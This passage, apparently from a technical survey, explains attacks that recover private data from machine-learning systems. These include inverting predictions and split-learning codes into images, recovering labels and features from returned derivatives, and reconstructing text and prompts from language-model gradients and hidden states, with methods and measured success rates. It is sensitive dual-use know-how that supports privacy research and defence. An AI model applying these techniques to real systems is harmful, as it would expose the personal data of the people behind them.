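Later papers often use this decoder as a baseline for class reconstruction, where it performs very poorly. Kahla and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 1.67% on CelebA. But they gave it a prediction of 100% for the target, the same input on which P2I's encoder failed. Their result is little evidence of how well the decoder recovers a photograph from that photograph's own prediction, one of the tasks it was designed for.

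A recogniser for 530 people returns 530 probabilities, of which only 529 are independent because they must add up to one. A colour photograph of $64\times64$ pixels has 12,288 values, so the decoder has to fill in the rest from what it learned about other faces. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a single prediction rarely produced a recognisable face, even when it came from a private photograph of the target. Combining several predictions worked much better. They took the logarithm of each prediction first, so that one large probability would not outweigh the many small ones.

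Small probabilities are valuable because an attacker can take their logarithms to recover the differences between logits. In vertical federated learning, this can let one party calculate another's data exactly. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) explains the attack, which Luo and colleagues devised. In the earlier example of a bank and an online shop, suppose that a trusted coordinator collects the intermediate results from both and gives the bank, the active party, only the final probabilities, so the bank never sees the shop's codes.

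If the model is a logistic regression, its logits are weighted sums of the features. Let $v_m$ be the weights for class $m$ on the bank's features and $w_m$ those on the shop's. Softmax implies that $\ln p_{m+1}-\ln p_m=z_{m+1}-z_m$, and so

$$(w_{m+1}-w_m)\cdot x_{\text{shop}}=\ln\frac{p_{m+1}}{p_m}-(v_{m+1}-v_m)\cdot x_{\text{bank}}$$

A bank that knows all the weights can compute everything except $x_{\text{shop}}$. With $k$ classes, it has $k-1$ equations in $x_{\text{shop}}$. If these equations are independent, the bank can recover up to $k-1$ unknown features exactly.

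For example, suppose there are three classes and two unknown features, and the bank's own features contribute nothing. The weights give the equations $x_1+x_2=\ln(p_2/p_1)$ and $x_1-x_2=\ln(p_3/p_2)$. The coordinator returns probabilities of 0.153, 0.340 and 0.507. The logarithms are 0.80 and 0.40, so the customer's features are $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$.

A yes-or-no prediction gives only one equation, so the bank can recover one unknown feature. With more unknowns than equations, it can still look for the smallest solution. Jiang and colleagues do better with output matching, in which they start from a guess and adjust it until the model returns the observed probabilities. They call this a gradient-based attack, but it uses only the gradient with respect to the input. The method also works on neural networks and needs a single prediction, while an earlier generator-based attack on networks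 needed more than 1,000.

The experiments tested logistic regression on four public datasets with 20 to 48 features. The error was zero when there were at most $k-1$ unknown features, as the algebra implies. With more unknown features, the error rose towards that of random guessing, but output matching was still up to two or three times more accurate than the smallest solution. The attacker inferred features more accurately when they correlated with features it already held. On neural networks, the error was close to zero when the other party supplied up to a tenth of the features, and it grew with the number of hidden layers.

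If the shop keeps its weights secret, the bank can estimate them from a few customers whose data it knows in full, perhaps employees who appear in both databases. For logistic regression, it needs about as many such customers as there are unknown features. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than ten records could be enough for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for a neural network. Encrypting the joint computation doesn't prevent this, because the bank works from the predictions it is supposed to receive.

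### Comparing predictions before and after an update

Many operators keep training a model as new data arrive. An outsider who submits the same inputs before and after an update can see how the predictions changed. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct the new training data from this difference. Their attacker submits 100 fixed images to a ten-class model, which gives 1,000 differences in probability.

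For a small update, the change in each probability is approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the model's weights. If the operator takes one plain gradient step on a new record, the weights change by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is that record's parameter gradient. The change in the prediction for a probe image $q$ is then

$$f_{\theta'}(q)-f_\theta(q)\approx-\eta\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(q)}{\partial\theta}\,g$$

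The attacker thus sees 1,000 combinations of the gradient's entries, while a federated server that receives gradients would see the entries themselves. A server in logit-sharing federated learning can make the same comparison if it receives a client's predictions for the same inputs in successive rounds.

The attacker in *Updates-Leak* doesn't know the weights, so they can't use this formula directly. They train a copy of the model on similar data, update the copy separately with 10,000 different records or sets of records, and note how its predictions change each time. They then train a network to infer the data from these changes.

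When the update contained a single record, the attacker identified its class 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% of the time on handwritten digits. Salem and colleagues compared the reconstructed images with a random image of the correct class, to separate what the attacker learned about the record from what they could have guessed from its label. The random image had 2.1 times the squared error of the reconstruction on CIFAR-10, but only 22% more on digits.

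Reconstructing an update of 100 records is much harder. The attacker uses a generator that can produce many images from one set of differences. The training loss compares each real image only with the closest generated one, which encourages the generator to cover all the real images. The attacker then generates 20,000 images, groups them into 100 clusters and keeps one from each.

The baseline here was the average image of each class. On CIFAR-10, its error was 60% higher than the attacker's, though the attacker's reconstructions were blurry, and an aeroplane appeared as a smudge on a blue background. On digits, the baseline's error was just 5.5% higher, so the attacker had learned little about individual digits beyond what the class averages would have shown. These results also assume that the attacker knows how many records the update contains. When Salem and colleagues trained the attacker's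 network on updates of ten records and tested it on updates of 100, even its estimates of how often each class occurred became much worse.

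## Experiments on the intermediate codes of split models

A ten-class model's prediction for a small colour photograph is ten numbers, far too few to determine the photograph's 3,072 pixel values. The intermediate code for the same photograph is much larger and can have more entries than the photograph itself. In ResNet-20, a standard classifier built from nine blocks of layers, the code has 8,192 numbers after the fourth block and 4,096 after the seventh.

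Like a prediction, a code belongs to a single record, so the attacker doesn't have to separate the records in a batch, as they would with an averaged gradient. By the data processing inequality, a deeper code can't contain more information about the photograph than a shallower one. ReLU and strides discard detail, and training doesn't require the model to preserve anything that doesn't help it classify.

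The attacker's main difficulty is usually that it doesn't know the layers that produced the code, because a split-learning server doesn't receive the client's weights. The experiments below use images and tabular data, and differ mostly in how much the attacker knows about those layers. The next section discusses the hidden states of language models, which are also codes.

### Reconstructing the inputs of a finished model

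*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) studies models that are already trained. A phone or camera runs the first layers, $f_1$, and sends the code $h$ to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The server is honest but curious and tries to recover the device's images.

If the server knows the device's weights, perhaps because the device uses a model that anyone can download, it can use output matching. It starts from a plain grey image and solves

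$$\min_{\hat x}\ \lVert f_1(\hat x)-h\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x)$$

where the total variation term again penalises speckled images. Deeper cuts need a larger $\lambda$, because the code says less about the image and the attacker has to rely more on what images generally look like.

A server that doesn't know the weights may still be able to submit its own images to the device and see the resulting codes. It can then train an inverse network to turn codes back into images, much like the decoders that reconstruct images from predictions.

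The hardest case is a server that can do neither. It still holds the later layers, so it trains substitute first layers on similar images until the two halves together classify the images correctly. It then runs output matching on the substitute, on the assumption that the substitute produces the same codes as the device.

The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) of reconstructed CIFAR-10 images when the model is split after the first, fourth or sixth convolutional layer. He et al. treat images with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

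| What the server has | First | Fourth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's weights | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries, similar images | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries, random noise only | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Similar images and the device's architecture | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Similar images only | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Attacks using queries worked about as well as attacks using the weights, and better at the first cut, where they reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 49.0 dB against 37.6 dB. A server with the weights could generate the same training pairs itself, so this gap is again due to the method, not the access. Training the inverse network on similar images instead of noise made little difference at the first cut but a large one at the fourth, where the network trained on noise mostly failed.

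When the server had neither the client's weights nor query access to its layers, the attack worked only at the shallowest split point, and only if the server knew the number and types of layers the client ran. In 2019 it was therefore reasonable to think that a client could protect its images by keeping its layers secret.

He and colleagues also split a small digit classifier at every layer. Reconstruction quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, and they recommended keeping at least one such layer on the device. A convolution combines only neighbouring pixels, while a fully connected layer mixes the whole image and usually returns fewer numbers than it receives. By contrast, a fully connected layer with a bias is the easiest layer to attack through its parameter gradient.

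### Searching for the image and the weights together

A server that takes part in split training is in the hardest of these positions because it can't submit images to the client without breaking the protocol, and the client's layers change at every step. However, it repeatedly receives a code for every private record during training.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assumed that the server knows the architecture of the client's layers but has no auxiliary data. The server guesses an image $\hat x$ and a set of weights $\hat\theta_1$. It then alternates between adjusting the image to bring $f_1(\hat\theta_1,\hat x)$ closer to the observed code and adjusting the weights with the image held fixed. Changing both at once usually worked badly.

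Many combinations of pixels and weights produce the same code. Suppose the client's layer multiplies one pixel by one weight and sends 0.6. The pixel could be 0.6 and the weight 1, or the pixel could be 0.3 and the weight 2. Penalising speckled images rules out some wrong answers, but many remain.

Averaged over six cuts, the mean squared error on trained models was 0.084 for handwritten digits and 0.083 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is worse than that of a plain grey image, which has an error of about 0.064, or roughly 12 dB. Squared error can be high even when a picture has the right shapes but the wrong brightness, and Erdoğan and colleagues describe some reconstructed digits and clothes as high quality. Later tests on larger networks were less favourable. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, ran UnSplit on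 ResNet-20 and got an error of about 0.066 at every cut, with nothing recognisable in the images.

UnSplit was more successful at copying the client's layers. With one layer at the client, the copy classified 97.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original. With six layers, the copy's accuracy fell to 63%. On all three datasets, image errors were slightly lower for trained clients than for untrained ones. Gradient matching usually gets harder as training proceeds, but the client sends a full code for each record no matter how well the model fits it.

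### Building a substitute client

Two later attacks give the server auxiliary images and use them to build a much better substitute for the client. The obvious way, which He and colleagues used, is to train the substitute until the server's own layers classify its codes correctly. PCAT, a 2023 attack, uses a similar method. Zhu and colleagues found that the substitute in a basic version classified the auxiliary images almost as well as the real client classified its own, but produced different codes, so a decoder trained on the substitute's codes failed on the client's.

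*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents the *Feature-Oriented Reconstruction Attack* (FORA), which compares the substitute's codes directly with the client's. Because the server has no private images to run through both models, it compares the two collections of codes rather than matched pairs. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the client's codes for private images from the substitute's codes for auxiliary images, while the substitute learns to produce codes that the discriminator misclassifies. Training also reduces the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between the two collections. Once the substitute's codes resemble the client's, the server trains an inverse network on the substitute and applies it to the client's stored codes.

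SDAR, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Its substitute must classify correctly through the server's layers and also fool a discriminator. A second discriminator trains the decoder to produce realistic images, and the decoder also receives the labels the client sent. Removing the first discriminator raised the error at the deepest cut from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing the second discriminator or the labels raised it only to 0.023.

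The table gives PSNR in decibels, and the ResNet-20 figures are converted from mean squared error. The four cuts, from shallowest to deepest, are layers 1 to 4 for MobileNet and ResNet-18, and blocks 4 to 7 for ResNet-20.

| Data and client's network | Attack | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | UnSplit | 11.0 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| | PCAT | 22.1 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
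| | FORA | 25.9 | 22.2 | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| CelebA faces, ResNet-18 | UnSplit | 9.3 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| | PCAT | 13.5 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| | FORA | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | UnSplit | 11.8 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| | PCAT | 16.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| | SDAR | 20.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 16.7 |

FORA did better than PCAT even though PCAT had some of the private images, 5% of them on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CelebA. FORA had only 5,000 images of similar objects or 10,000 faces from other collections, and didn't know the client's architecture. But at MobileNet's fourth cut, all three attacks scored lower than a grey image would. The comparison with SDAR is also imperfect, because Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of PCAT from its published description.

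At ResNet-20's last cut, the client held 15 of the 20 layers, and SDAR still recovered clearly recognisable images. Even when the client held every convolutional layer, leaving the server with 650 weights, the attack's error was still falling at the end of training. Moving the cut deeper evidently helps the client, but how much depends on the network. Doubling the number of filters in each layer doubles the size of the codes the client sends, and SDAR did better the wider the model was. UnSplit and PCAT had originally succeeded on wide models with shallow cuts.

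Neither attack needs many auxiliary images. SDAR's error at the deepest cut rose from 0.021 to 0.030 when the auxiliary data was only 5% as large as the private dataset. FORA's reconstructions kept their outlines and most of their detail with 1,000 images. FORA could also reconstruct animals using auxiliary images of only vehicles and other objects, though its SSIM fell from 0.83 to 0.77. SDAR is less flexible, because its auxiliary images can't include classes that the client's data lack.

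The quality of reconstructed faces depended more on the source of the auxiliary images. On CelebA, FORA's SSIM at the second cut was 0.48 with photographs from FFHQ and 0.78 with other photographs from CelebA. Photographs from the same collection share framing and alignment, which the inverse network can learn. A real attacker may not have such images, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

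The U-shaped arrangement, in which the client keeps the labels and the last layers, doesn't stop either attack. FORA uses neither the labels nor the server's layers. SDAR trains a second substitute for the client's last layers and gives it some deliberately wrong labels so that it doesn't memorise the auxiliary data. With this change, SDAR reconstructed images about as well as before and inferred around 98% of the private CIFAR-10 labels at every cut. PCAT's label accuracy dropped to chance at the deepest cut.

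These attacks take little computation. Each training step took about 0.17 seconds with SDAR running alongside, compared with more than an hour for UnSplit. A server that breaks the protocol can obtain more information.

### Codes with most of their values removed

Codes can be larger than the images they come from, so engineers often have the device send only the largest values and treat the rest as zero. Some researchers have suggested that this also protects privacy, because the server receives less. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, August 2026) tested this suggestion.

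Hoefler and colleagues cut ResNet-18 after its second group of layers. For a $64\times64$ photograph from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the code has 8,192 entries. Keeping the largest 5% leaves 409 of them. The device must send both the values and their positions, so they tested the two separately, with one message that contained only the correct positions and another that contained the correct values at random positions.

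They compared two attackers. The first knows the device's weights and searches for an image whose code matches the one the device sent, as in the white-box attack of He and colleagues. The second runs auxiliary images through the device's layers and trains an inverse network to recover the images from their codes. The table shows SSIM for both attackers on TinyImageNet, and the inverse network's results on FaceScrub. The last column is the share of reconstructed faces that a face recogniser matched to the right person out of 211, where guessing would give 0.5%.

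| What the device sends | Image search | Inverse network | FaceScrub, inverse network | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole code | 0.436 | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 0.213 | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.059 | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions | 0.036 | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

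Almost all the information the inverse network needed was in the positions. Each position in a convolutional code stands for one visual feature at one place in the image, so a list of the strongest positions roughly describes what is where. Shuffling either the features or the places made the reconstructions no better than those from random positions. The list takes less than 300 bytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for the whole code at 16 bits per value. The server classified 49.8% of the images correctly from the list and 53.1% from the whole code.

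When Hoefler and colleagues trained the inverse network on entirely different people, the recogniser still identified the right person 20.8% of the time from positions alone, which suggests that memorising the people in the training images doesn't fully explain the network's success.

They also varied the number of auxiliary images. On TinyImageNet, with messages containing only positions, the inverse network reached an SSIM of 0.173 with 100 images and 0.414 with 100,000. The image search scored 0.059. That 100 images were enough to beat it mostly reflects the weakness of the search, since an inverse network that receives random positions, which reveal nothing about the image, scores 0.142. The search handled whole codes reasonably well but had no good way to match a list of positions. On faces, it even scored higher when the positions were partly shuffled (0.161) than when they were correct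 (0.076).

Both attackers could use the device's layers. A server in split training would first need a substitute client, as in FORA or SDAR, whose codes match the device's closely enough for the inverse network to work.

### Labels in the returned derivatives

Split training also sends back the derivative of the loss with respect to the code. What each party holds determines which party sees this derivative and whether it reveals anything new.

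| Arrangement | Who sees the codes | Who sees the derivatives | What the observer may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client has the records, server has the labels | Server | Client | Server: the records |
| U-shaped, client has records and labels | Server | Server, at the end of its layers; client, for its own codes | Server: the records and labels |
| One company has the features, another has the labels | Label owner | Feature owner | Label owner: the features. Feature owner: the labels |
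| Server has public features, device has private features and the label | Device | Server | Server: the private features and label |

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, studied the third arrangement. A media platform knows what its users watch, and an advertiser knows which of them bought its product. The platform computes a code $h$ for each user. The advertiser turns it into a logit $z$ and a probability of purchase $p$, and returns

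$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h}=(p-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The platform doesn't know the advertiser's layers, but it knows which user each derivative belongs to.

Suppose the model gives each of two users a 10% chance of buying and $\partial z/\partial h$ is $(0.5,1)$ for both. If the first user buys, the advertiser returns $-0.9\times(0.5,1)=(-0.45,-0.9)$. If the second doesn't, the advertiser returns $0.1\times(0.5,1)=(0.05,0.1)$. The buyer's derivative is nine times as long as the non-buyer's and points the opposite way.

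The gradient's length helps distinguish buyers from non-buyers because purchases are rare and hard to predict. Even keen customers often don't buy, so the model seldom gives anyone a high probability, and its error is larger for buyers. Li and colleagues measured the leak by the chance that a random buyer gets a higher score than a random non-buyer (the AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Criteo, an online advertising dataset, length alone gave an AUC above 0.9 throughout the first 500 training steps.

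The attack that used the derivatives' direction scored 1, though Li and colleagues made it slightly easier by giving the platform one buyer's derivative to compare with the others. The attack works because the factor $p-y$ is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else, which also lets a server read labels from the last layer's parameter gradient. The derivatives therefore fall into two opposing groups as long as $\partial z/\partial h$ points in roughly the same direction for all users, as it did in these experiments. It always does if the advertiser has only one linear layer, but with a deeper network the direction could vary between users. Without that example of a buyer's derivative, the platform can take the smaller group to be the buyers.

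Both methods need a yes-or-no label and rely on one answer being rarer than the other. UnSplit includes an attack that handles more classes. It tries every label in a randomly initialised copy of the label owner's layers and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the observed gradient. Its accuracy was perfect only when the label owner had a single layer.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, extended this idea to deeper networks. The feature owner stores every code and returned derivative, then replays the training with an invented model in place of the label owner's and an invented label $y_i'$ for each record. Writing $p_i'$ for the invented model's predictions and $\ell_i'$ for its losses, it adjusts both the model and the labels to minimise

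$$\mathbb E\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\ell_i'}{\partial h_i}-\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial h_i}\Big\rVert+\lambda_1\frac{\mathbb E[H(y_i',p_i')]}{H(P_y)}+\lambda_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_y\,\Vert\,P_{y'})$$

The first term pushes the invented model to return the same derivatives as the real one did. The second contains the cross-entropy $H(y_i',p_i')$, which is small only when each label is definite and the model predicts it. The third keeps the overall label proportions, $P_{y'}$, close to the true ones, $P_y$, which the attacker must know beforehand. Matching the derivatives alone can leave the search stuck on a wrong solution, and the other two terms help prevent this.

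ExPLoit recovered up to 99.96% of the labels on its best dataset and 94.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It needed no labelled examples and worked even when the label owner's part of the model had as many as eight layers. An earlier attack, which trained a classifier on the codes and a few labelled examples, recovered 91.5% of the labels on handwritten digits but only 15.3% on CIFAR-100. That attack is limited by how well its classifier learns the task. ExPLoit doesn't have this limit because every returned derivative depends on the true label.

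### Trying every combination of private features

The derivatives can also reveal private features held by the party that computes them. Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning*, considered the last arrangement in the table above. An online shop's server runs the first and larger part of a recommendation model on public information about products. It sends the resulting code to a phone, which adds private features such as the user's age group, computes the prediction and the loss, and returns the loss's derivative with respect to the code.

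The EXACT attack assumes that the server has the phone's weights and that every private feature has a limited number of possible values. For every combination of values, the server runs the phone's layers itself and computes the derivative the phone would have returned. It keeps the combination whose derivative is closest to the real one. This is gradient matching by exhaustive search instead of gradient descent, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum.

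On the Adult Income dataset, drawn from census records, the private features were gender (2 values), race (5), relationship (6) and marital status (7), and the label was whether the person earned more than \$50,000. That makes $2\times5\times6\times7\times2=840$ combinations. The server needed 20 milliseconds per combination, or 16.8 seconds per person.

Qiu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases the attacker finds with the share of its guesses that are right. A perfect attack scores 1. The attack scored at least 0.98 on all four features. Guessing from the server's own features scored 0.79 for gender and 0.17 for marital status, so the derivatives helped a great deal, especially with marital status. Scores were between 0.93 and 0.98 on a bank's marketing data and between 0.80 and 0.90 on advertising records from the shopping site Taobao. The attack recovered the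 labels perfectly on all three datasets. The people whose data the server recovered weren't in the model's training set, so the leak didn't depend on the model having memorised them.

EXACT works less well as the number of private features grows. With seven in the Adult data, there are over a million combinations, and many produce nearly the same derivative. The score fell to 0.81 for gender and 0.25 for race, though EXACT still recovered the label perfectly. A feature that the model barely uses causes a similar problem. When Qiu and colleagues added one to the Taobao data, the attack could hardly recover it, with a score of 0.06, because changing it made almost no difference to the derivative. Adding this feature also made the others somewhat harder to recover, and the score for age group fell from 0.83 to 0.69.

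## Experiments on language models

A language model splits text into discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. GPT-2, an older model with publicly available weights, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An image reconstructed with small errors in every pixel still looks good, but a search that ends slightly away from a token's embedding may land nearest to a different word. The first gradient-matching attacks on text therefore produced only approximate results, and only for short sentences in small batches.

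The fixed vocabulary also helps the attacker, who can try a candidate token and check whether it fits the observed message exactly. Trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about $10^{94}$ checks, but trying every token at each position in turn takes about a million. Several of the most successful attacks rely on a way to check one token at a time.

### Testing tokens against a gradient

The embedding table has one row per token. As in the keyboard models described earlier, the rows with non-zero gradients can show which tokens occur in the private text, though not their order. But many models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use the same table to score candidates for the next token. Softmax gives every candidate some probability, so every row receives a non-zero gradient.

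Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, measured how much it matters whether a model has separate tables for its input and output embeddings. In Pythia-160M, a small model with separate tables, they found 866 of the 921 tokens in the private text and no false ones. In GPT-2, which shares one table, they found 875 of 906, but with about four false tokens for every true one.

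*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that doesn't need the embedding gradient. It uses the attention layers, in which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each attention layer multiplies its input vectors by several weight matrices, one of which, $W_Q$, produces what are called queries. If the rows of $Z$ are the input vectors for all $b$ tokens in the batch, and $Q=ZW_Q$, then

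$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_Q}=Z^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. If there are fewer tokens than numbers in each vector, and $\partial\mathcal L/\partial Q$ has full rank, the columns span the same subspace as the tokens' vectors. The attacker can then measure how far the vector of any token in the vocabulary lies from that subspace.

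Suppose each token's vector has three numbers and the private text has two tokens, with vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. All the columns of the gradient lie in the plane $x_1+x_2=x_3$. A third token from the vocabulary, with vector $(1,1,0)$, lies 1.15 from this plane, so the attacker rules it out. If that token had also been in the text, the columns would have spanned the whole space, and every candidate would have passed the test. This is the rank limit from the section on proofs, and it applies to the total number of tokens in the batch, not the number of sentences.

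In the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position, so the attacker can test the whole vocabulary. The attacker then uses the second layer, where each vector also depends on other tokens, to put the tokens in order. GPT-2 and most chatbots are decoders, in which a vector depends only on its own token and those before it, so the attacker can extend each partial sentence one token at a time, compute the resulting vector and check it against the second layer's gradient. With 32 sentences containing 391 tokens, the first-layer test left fewer than 300 candidates for the opening words, and the second-layer test left only the correct 32.

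The table gives ROUGE-2 scores, which measure how many pairs of neighbouring tokens the attacker recovered, for sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 99.7 |

Larger models have longer vectors, so their gradients reveal larger batches. The attack on 128 sentences took more than two hours per batch. DAGER can also recover long passages if the batch is small. It used GPT-2's gradient to recover a 512-token passage from a court document perfectly. LAMP, a 2022 attack that combines gradient matching with a language model's estimate of how plausible the text is, scored only 10.1 on the same task, even on a measure that counts matching single tokens in any order. DAGER also worked after several local training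 steps. When a client made ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four, the attack's ROUGE-2 score was 94.7.

Encoders such as BERT are harder to attack because each vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences. On film reviews, *DAGER* reports a ROUGE-2 score of 100 for a single sentence, 50.1 for a batch of four and 11.4 for a batch of eight.

### Searching for the nearest subspace

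DAGER accepts or rejects each token by applying a fixed cut-off to its distance from the subspace. Rounding errors can push a true token past the cut-off, and if the attacker loses the first word of a sentence, the rest is usually lost too. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, June 2026) minimises this distance instead. For each position in a decoder's text, the attacker starts from 500 random vectors and adjusts each one to reduce its distance from the subspaces of the first 15 layers. The attacker then keeps the best vector and picks the token whose embedding is closest to it in direction.

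For encoders, the attacker adjusts the whole batch at once. Several reconstructions can converge to the same private sentence and still have a low distance, so the attacker adds a second term that requires the reconstructed vectors to span the entire subspace. Removing this term lowered the share of tokens recovered from batches of four sentences, measured by ROUGE-1, from 72.2 to 41.4.

Kalikman and colleagues tested decoders on Gemma-3-4B, with 16 tokens per sequence. TIGER's ROUGE-1 score was 98.8 for one sequence and 92.2 for a batch of eight, compared with 93.7 and 85.8 for DAGER. TIGER's lead was much larger when the gradients were less exact. When the client stored gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit format, TIGER scored 94.5 on batches of four and DAGER scored zero. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to each gradient entry also reduced DAGER to zero, while TIGER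 still scored 83.9 on batches of eight.

Those zeros may partly reflect how the test was set up. *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for Llama models at 16-bit precision, so that precision alone doesn't make the attack fail, and other cut-offs might have worked better on Gemma. TIGER's attacker also has the advantage of knowing the batch size and the length of every sequence.

On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder, TIGER scored 60.3 for a batch of 16 sequences of 16 tokens, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. TIGER recovered tokens better than it recovered their order. For a single sequence of 256 tokens, its ROUGE-1 was 64.5, but its ROUGE-L, which counts only tokens in the right order, was 26.5. An adversary can still learn a name or a diagnosis from words in the wrong order.

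### One client reading another's text

DAGER and TIGER assume a server that sees one client's gradient. In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues published an attack by one client on the others. The attacker is honest but curious, since it follows the protocol and only looks at what it receives, though the term in the abstract is "malicious client". As explained earlier, a client can work out the other clients' average gradient from two successive rounds of shared weights. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need any individual client's message.

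The average usually covers too many tokens for DAGER's test, so the attacker instead builds candidate sentences from the list of tokens found in the embedding gradient, adding one token at a time and keeping the most promising beginnings. The most promising continuations read like natural language and fit the gradient of the model's output layer. That layer's gradient for a token contains the hidden states, the model's internal vectors, from every point where the token came next in the private text.

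Most candidates are still wrong. To check one, the attacker computes the gradient the sentence would have contributed and looks for it in the average. If the sentence is real, its tokens should all give the same scale, for example 1/128. The attacker accepts a candidate if at least three different tokens give the same scale and one of them is near the end, which rules out sentences that are right only at the beginning. The attacker then subtracts the accepted sentences' contributions and searches again, much as in the peeling attack on images.

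In Shrikanth and colleagues' main result, the attacker recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, from averages covering up to four times as many tokens as there are numbers in the model's hidden state. Individual tests gave higher and lower figures. In one set of tests on Pythia-160M, four clients each contributed 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences from film reviews, 117 from medical papers and 123 from emails of the energy company Enron. On the film reviews, the attacker found 51 sentences in the first pass and the other 49 by peeling.

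The attack can go beyond DAGER's limit because part of the check uses a wider layer, where the limit is on the number of different tokens rather than the total. This works for models such as Pythia and GPT-J, which run their attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. Most models, including GPT-2, run them one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, and 38 of them were exactly right. It found none when eight clients contributed 64 sentences each.

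Even on Pythia, the abstract's claim of "100% precision" doesn't hold for long texts. With emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences contained errors. Recovery also fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew. Adding noise stopped the attack completely at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

DAGER and two other attacks reportedly recovered no sentence exactly, even from averages of only a few gradients. The scoring partly explains DAGER's result. When a model learns to predict the next token, the last token of a sentence serves only as a target, so its vector doesn't contribute to the attention gradient. DAGER can therefore recover every token except the last, and the sentence still won't count as recovered.

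### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

In split inference, a user's device sends the server a language model's hidden states, which are intermediate vectors, one for each token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states, even in the last token's vector alone.

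The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the weights. In a standard decoder, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two states differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the states coincide. They also show that a step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume onto a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training. A model with a limited context has only finitely many possible prompts, so the conclusion holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

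They also searched for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, which form about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same last state in any of the models they tested. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, above the threshold of $10^{-6}$ for treating two states as equal.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take only $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a last state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so this limit may never matter for text that people write.

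Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts from a model's hidden states with an algorithm called SipIt. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state. The attacker then keeps that token fixed and finds the second in the same way, and so on. SipIt uses the input gradient to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

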